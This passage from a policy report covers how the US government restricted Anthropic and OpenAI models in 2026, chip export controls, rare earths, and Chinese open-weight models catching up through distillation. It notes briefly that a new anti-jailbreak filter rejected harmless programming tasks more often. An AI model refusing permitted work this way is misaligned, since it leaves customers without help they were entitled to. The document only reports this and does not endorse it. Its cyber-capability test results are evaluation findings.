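For the next two weeks Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company had made significant progress and could supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use the model. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

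On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed, as a condition, to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the kind of request behind the jailbreak. The Decoder noted that the filter rejected harmless programming tasks more often, which made the model somewhat less useful to customers.

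The order continued to affect foreign defenders after it ended. When Fable 5 returned, The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to the American organisations approved on 26 June. Anthropic had given foreign partners access to Mythos Preview, but the government's first list for its successor included none outside the United States. The order may also explain part of ENISA's wait until September.

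### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released it on 26 June to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving customers one by one, according to Quartz (2026).

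OpenAI complied but objected in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July.

This restriction needed no legal order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, after which no request from the administration was truly voluntary. The timing supports that view, but OpenAI also sells to the Pentagon and had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the administration.

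The GPT-5.6 request removed an important fallback for other countries. A government that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, as the EU did in the spring, but competition between the companies gives it little protection against the state that regulates them all. In late June the US government was restricting the newest models of both companies at once, so an ally that wanted the best tools for finding flaws had no other American supplier of the same quality.

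### The trusted partner programme

In July the administration began deciding which companies and agencies could use new frontier models before the public, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Previously, Anthropic and OpenAI chose. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just waited 12 days for clearance.

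The administration finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but did not publish it. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The exemption is odd on security grounds, since a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, but the strongest American models are closed, so it does not cover them.

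Membership in the trusted partner programme is now valuable because it gives companies the most advanced models before their competitors can buy them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes heavy demand for places and little understanding of how to get one. The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two criticisms are not independent, but the administration could answer both by publishing the framework.

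The European Union also claims a right to examine frontier models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office does so under published legal powers, while the American executive order relies on a classified threshold. Companies and allied governments can therefore read the European rules and prepare for them, but they can't do the same for the American threshold.

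### What allies were able to change

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met at Evian in France while the order was in force. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also attended, so it was an obvious chance to settle which allies would count as trusted partners. RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusion on access. The main news was that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. European governments, which had lost access to the models, had no part in the negotiation that would restore it.

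Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own AI. Christakis (2026) disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. The evidence mostly supports Christakis on intent, since the US government made no demand of any ally and Americans lost the models too. But a European hospital or ministry that depends on an American model still has to plan for the possibility that Washington will cut off access, whatever it intended in June.

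Britain had more to lose than most allies, because its AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tested American models before release. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Washington may not have been the only cause of AISI's difficulties. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

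The administration dropped the request about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, says that American developers can again share models with AISI before release. Neither government has explained the change. One plausible reason is that excluding AISI deprives American companies of a skilled tester. An ally without a similar tester would have less reason to expect a reversal.

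### How much leverage the order gave

The US government showed that it could take a frontier model away from the whole world in an evening. The order did not test whether threatening to do this would give Washington the leverage to change another state's behaviour, because the US asked foreign governments for nothing. The only party known to have made concessions was Anthropic, an American company.

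Americans also bore much of the harm from the order. Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public, lost its two newest products for more than two weeks, and American companies and agencies lost them too. The order also shut out some of Anthropic's researchers, whom Rozenshtein thought the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government. Axios reported that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities as well. If Americans rely on software or networks that those allies run, unrepaired flaws in them also endanger the United States.

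A longer ban would have put more pressure on foreign users, but also given them more reason to switch suppliers. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause pushes developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. RUSI expects more countries to adopt open-weight models or build their own, though it doubts that this will bring real independence. There is little sign yet that the June order caused anyone to switch. Eighteen days is a short time to replace a supplier, and several of the European and British plans that RUSI cites were probably already in preparation.

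The government can reply that the order was a safety recall and should not be judged as an attempt at coercion. If so, it succeeded, because Anthropic added a filter, promised to report misuse and had Fable 5 back on sale within three weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that Washington would do better to regulate it at home. Their objection is strongest over the long run, but an order can keep foreigners from using a new model for a few months after it appears, and in cybersecurity that delay may matter.

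The threat of another cut-off matters most to states that have no good substitute. A state can protect itself by running a model on its own computers, where no American order can switch it off. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a US ally that wants this protection must either accept a weaker model or rely on a Chinese one.

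## US export controls on AI chips

A government that wants to run models on its own computers has to buy the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it announced limits on how many chips most other countries could buy, then abandoned them four months later. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted the computing power that data centres abroad can rent to Chinese companies.

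Unlike AI models, chips can't be copied, so control over them should last longer. But a chip's owner can rent it over the internet to customers who would not be allowed to buy it.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, most often at the American company Nvidia. Its engineers lay out billions of switches using software that comes mainly from three US-based firms. Nvidia then sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips by printing the design layer by layer onto discs of silicon.

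TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest layers, drawing patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Older machines can produce similar patterns only by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and produces more defective chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. The finished processor goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Server makers assemble the packages into racks, and data centre owners supply the electricity and cooling.

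| Stage | Dominant firms | Governments that can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Germany, through Siemens |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands; United States, through American parts |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
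| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan; United States, through American tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States; the country where the site stands |

Only the United States has some legal reach at every stage of the chip supply chain. Much of that reach comes from the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or tools. Every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so the US government can forbid TSMC to ship a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai even though the chip never enters the United States.

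### How a central position becomes a means of coercion

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of finance, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because new members gain most by joining the hubs that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

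Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its records to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure. To use a hub on its territory in these ways, a state also needs laws and agencies that can give its companies orders. American export law has supplied both for decades.

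Chips fit the theory well, except that a company cut off from new Nvidia chips still has its old ones, whereas a bank cut off from SWIFT can't send its next payment. A chip control therefore slows the growth of a rival's capability but leaves its existing capability mostly intact. The control has to hold for years to have much effect, and in that time the rival can look for smugglers, rent chips elsewhere or build its own chip industry.

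### From a ban on China to a worldwide system

The October 2022 controls required a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the machines used to make them. The US government's concern at the time was military. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, repeats the finding that even small numbers of chips could help Chinese military and intelligence services with weapons design, electronic warfare and surveillance.

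Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections between them, which fell just outside the limits. In October 2023 the department changed the limits to cover these chips. It also began to require licences for chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, since they could otherwise buy through a subsidiary in a third country. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines to the controls.

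The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, had a much wider aim. By then officials were worried about large clusters as well as small shipments, because training a frontier model requires a large cluster. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The tier included only 10 of the EU's 27 members, leaving out Poland and Portugal, among others. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, where applicants for a licence could expect a refusal. Most countries, including India, Brazil, Israel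 and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

### What the rule allowed India to buy

Each middle-tier country could install chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million by the end of 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when the rule came out, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is roughly 15,800.

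At 15,800 per H100, the limit of 790 million equals 50,000 chips. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so India's whole allowance would have filled one data centre of about 70 megawatts. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using 27 times as much power. The limit was the same for every country in the tier, so Luxembourg could have bought as many chips as India.

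The rule had several exceptions that raised the total. The table converts them into H100s in the same way.

| Buyer | Limit in the rule | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | about 2 MW |
| India, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 | about 70 MW |
| India, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | about 100,000 | about 140 MW |
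| One approved Indian company, in India, by 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 | about 450 MW |

An approved company could have built more than six times the basic allowance for its whole country. To win approval, it had to accept American security requirements and disclose its dealings with governments and armed forces in embargoed countries. India's government could double the national allowance only by promising the US government that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. Both provisions gave the United States influence over how other countries ran their data centres, in exchange for chips they could not get elsewhere.

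The Bureau of Industry and Security openly set these companies' allowances at the size of cluster it thought would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the largest. Its stated reason was the risk that chips or model weights would leak to China, but the rule would also have written a gap between rich allies and everyone else into American law.

The rule also favoured American cloud companies over local owners. An approved American firm had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could place up to 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A firm with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's own basic allowance. Indians could have rented plenty of computing power, but on machines subject to American law. The rule did not limit the use of American models over the internet, which the Commerce Department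 blocked in June 2026.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The protests had some merit, because a country that Washington treats as a smuggling risk has reason to look for another supplier, and Nvidia would have lost sales in the meantime. But no other supplier could have delivered comparable chips in large numbers in 2025, so in its first years the rule would probably have caused more resentment than switching between suppliers.

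### Sales to China resume

In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. It agreed to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 but more memory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, one of which is that the exported chips' total performance must not exceed half that of the chips shipped to customers in the United States. This ceiling is generous, given that a year earlier Washington had planned to limit India to 50,000 chips of the same power.

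Supporters of selling Nvidia's chips to China argue that Chinese companies will then spend less on Huawei's, leaving China's own chip industry with less money and its developers dependent on American technology. Opponents argue that China's AI companies are short of computing power now, and that every H200 they buy eases the shortage. Which side is right depends mainly on how soon Huawei could make enough good chips. If that is many years away, the United States gives up much more than it gains by selling.

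The US Bureau of Industry and Security also required export applicants to list the chips' remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and to have an independent laboratory test every shipment. This is an example of the panopticon effect, because even an approved sale gives the US government information about China's AI industry.

### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies could use the best American chips more simply by renting them. A data centre in Malaysia could legally import Nvidia chips and let engineers in Beijing train models on them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needed a licence to receive chips. The guidance did not stop the company from renting them from someone else.

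Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s drawing roughly a megawatt. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them.

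The rule regulates the chips themselves. It does not treat remote use of them as an export, and many lawyers doubt that the law would allow it to. The rule also covers later changes in what the chips are used for, so an operator that imported chips for local banks needs a licence before it rents them to a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works because a data centre must keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

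The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there are more likely to divert them. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but restored part of its effect for these five countries.

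The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor, could be hard to police. Operators need no licence to run these systems, so a Chinese social media company can keep renting large numbers of chips for them. The same chips can train a language model, and a data centre owner cannot easily tell the two jobs apart without inspecting the customer's work.

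Officials will also review licence applications case by case, whereas the Diffusion Rule presumed that China would be refused. This gives the White House something to bargain with. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The rule became public on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

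### The bills before Congress

Many members of Congress want limits that a president can't bargain away. Three bills are now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act would have chips' locations verified after export, which is meant to make smuggling harder. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, and American controls on these work only if the Netherlands and Japan apply similar ones.

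The AI OVERWATCH Act was added to the Senate's version of the NDAA in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December all three acts were in the House's bill and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. A ban on Blackwell chips would still let the administration decide whether to allow sales of the H200.

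### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

China has about a tenth of the world's recent AI computing power, and export controls are probably one of the main reasons it does not have more. American companies also spend far more, so the controls do not explain the whole difference. The effect of the controls on Chinese models is harder to see, because the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones.

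*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides the most specific evidence, though it relies on unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

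Neither case yet shows that the November rule has slowed anyone. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off. Z.AI's delay began before the rule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, another way to catch up. Z.AI also partly worked around its shortage. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

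Even if Moonshot's forecast is right, the loss would be moderate. A company's best model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. The longer interval alone would put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, and up to six just before a release. The loss would be greater if Moonshot also had less computing power to train each model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months, the top of the range Dan Wang had already estimated.

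Early signs suggest that the rule is affecting the rental market. Data centre owners in Asia were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19. Prices also move for other reasons, but one would expect them to fall if large Chinese customers were leaving.

Smuggling, which may account for a third of China's AI computing power, weakens every version of the controls. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region.

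China's own chip industry is growing, but from a low level. In June 2025 Kessler, the export control chief, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was then selling millions, most of them faster. Kessler's estimate is now well out of date, and he had reason to play down Huawei's output because a low figure makes the controls look effective. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it must use older machines and expose each fine layer several times. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered the memory that AI chips need. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

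### China's hold on rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong permanent magnets used in electric motors, missiles, fighter aircraft and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. Other countries have the ore, but they let China take over refining, which is dirty and not very profitable.

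China has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American chip controls. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in radar, night-vision equipment and ammunition. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths and magnets made with them. Within weeks, a magnet shortage forced Ford to stop work at a factory in Chicago.

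The largest confrontation came that autumn. On 29 September the United States issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. These copied the logic of the foreign direct product rule by requiring a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value.

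After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended its October restrictions, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports. Washington had given up an export control, at least for a year, in a negotiation over minerals. This concession is better evidence of successful coercion than anything the chip controls have produced, because they have slowed China without getting it to change a policy.

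Restricting rare earths does damage faster than restricting chips. A factory that needs rare-earth magnets stops when its stocks run out, while a data centre without new chips keeps running and gradually falls behind. Rare earths therefore give more leverage in a short crisis. But the United States and its allies could build refineries and magnet factories within several years if they were willing to pay for them, and China has spent longer than that trying to make an EUV machine.

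Fear of China's response may already limit how far American presidents go with export controls. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected when the three chip bills were added to the defence bill in July. The November rule came out during what Tang calls a "fragile truce on trade". If Congress writes the ban on Blackwell chips into law, the administration will be less able to offer chips in exchange for minerals.

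## Chinese open-weight models and how quickly rivals catch up

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that within a day it had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model. It also ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models and cost 40 per cent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot would publish the weights on 27 July, so that companies and governments could run the model on their own systems.

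Chip controls had been in force for almost four years by then. If Chinese companies can match each American advance within months and give the resulting models away, a state's control of frontier models may not last long enough to give it much influence.

### How many months behind

On an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. The highest-scoring open models in its data were Chinese.

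The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found a larger gap, putting it about eight months behind the frontier. The British institute AISI found a gap in hacking skills of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

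Kimi K3 prompted new estimates of how far Chinese models lag. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they might now be only two or three months behind, while an unnamed Anthropic executive said that same week that Claude was 6 to 12 months ahead. Guancha's *中国AI只差两三个月* (2026) reports both figures, citing Bloomberg. Neither person is neutral, since Stoica co-founded Arena, whose rankings had just made K3 famous, and the executive works for the company that makes Claude.

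The newest figure is from 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3's successor had matched one American model's level within 93 days. But it was still 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on a different index.

| Comparison | Date | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and US models | average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
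| Best open and closed models | average, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and one US model | December 2026 | about 3 | EconoTimes |

### Turning scores into months

The gap in months between a follower and the leaders is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level. New models appear only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score seldom equals that of an earlier leader. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the gap. Counting from the leading model that scored just above the follower makes the gap look too short, while counting from the one just below makes it look too long. The third way is to fit a smooth trend to the leaders' scores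 and find the date when the trend reached the follower's score.

Estimates of how far a Chinese model trails the leaders depend heavily on the method. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. That was five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, and eight and a half months after OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Using the trend in leading scores instead gives a lag of about seven months. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days after K2.6 came out, so the leaders had gained about one point a month since GPT-5, and at that rate they passed 151.6 in late September 2025. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes GPT-5.5's score.

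CAISI's comparison of Kimi K3 with American models uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A 400-point lead on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if the leading model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points lower will solve it about one time in eleven. CAISI's estimate of K3's hacking ability had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

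Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is easy to misread. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. That same month, CAISI tested the model it placed eight months behind. Both figures can be right, because a few per cent on a benchmark may represent months of work if the leaders' own scores are rising slowly.

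### Why benchmarks may understate the gap

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to compare models from all periods on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a follower can match their scores while the leaders continue to improve at things the benchmark does not measure.

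Developers also train hardest for the skills that customers and rankings reward. K3 did much worse at hacking than at coding. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored an average of 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

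In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16, so K3 was roughly five months behind on this test.

Other features of the tests make the gap look too wide. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for the tasks. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. For a foreign hacker, the gap between K3 and the public version of an American model is therefore smaller than the measured gap. The measured gap is closer to the difference between K3 and what an American agency might have.

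### How distillation works

Distillation makes catching up cheaper. A "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" in four steps.

1. The developer collects questions that call for the skill it wants, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
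4. It trains the student on the rest. The student predicts each next word of a saved answer, and training adjusts its parameters so that the teacher's actual word becomes more probable.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters reported the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

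But Qwen had already learned language and most of its knowledge from trillions of words, a stage of training that takes a large cluster of chips. Ten thousand examples can teach such a model to reason more carefully but cannot replace that stage. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

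On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. US officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

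The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress is due to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

K3 offers some evidence for each view. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's best answers. The Decoder points out that this would explain K3's uneven results, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few good responses to them. But the results could also be uneven because Moonshot gave little attention to hacking.

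The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic sold that model to the public for three days in June and then, after the government's order, from 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had less than three weeks of ordinary access. That is enough time to collect answers for a last round of training, but far too little to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot may have used older Claude models for longer. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, so even on the American account, distillation does not fully explain K3.

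According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the American companies Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM and more than 20 others, later joined by OpenAI, rejected the claim that Kimi was stolen and asked the government not to restrict a technique that every major lab uses. Some of these companies profit from open models, most obviously Nvidia, which sells chips to run them. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have also begun to build products on Chinese models, so developers in each country borrow from the other.

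If the US government is right about distillation, American companies could widen their lead by limiting who can query their models, since rivals need to query a model to distil it. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos therefore protect its lead as well as other people's networks. But companies earn their money by answering queries, so they cannot withhold their best models from everyone for long.

### Theories that make adoption decisive

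A state that has obtained a good model still has to put it to use. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that whether armed forces take up a new technology depends on how much money it requires and how far they must change their training, careers and habits to benefit from it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both money and organisational change, and few navies ever mastered them.

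In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine rather than to any single weapon. He expected it to spread quickly and give the first user only a short advantage if commercial companies drove its development. He expected the leaders to keep their advantage for longer if the important uses were specifically military or needed very expensive computing. Frontier AI now partly fits both cases. Models cost billions of dollars to develop, but open weights have made them cheap to obtain, so for many armed forces the larger obstacle is probably organisational.

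Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes a related argument about whole economies. Ding thinks a state's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates the newest industries, which is the common explanation. A general-purpose technology is one that is useful in almost every industry, such as electricity.

Ding's best test of this is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the most advanced chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Its universities, like Britain's, were ahead of America's in science. Yet the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could assemble a product from interchangeable parts. American firms used them first for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually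 cars. The country had relatively few great scientists but plenty of competent mechanical engineers, many of them from new technical colleges, and its industries agreed on common standards, such as those for screw threads. A method that worked in one factory could therefore move easily to another.

On this view, which country has more ordinary engineers able to fit AI into factories, hospitals and offices matters more than whether an American or a Chinese lab has the best model in a given month. Ding thought the United States was better placed than China in this respect. Cheap open models could help China catch up, and Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation partly to get AI into manufacturing.

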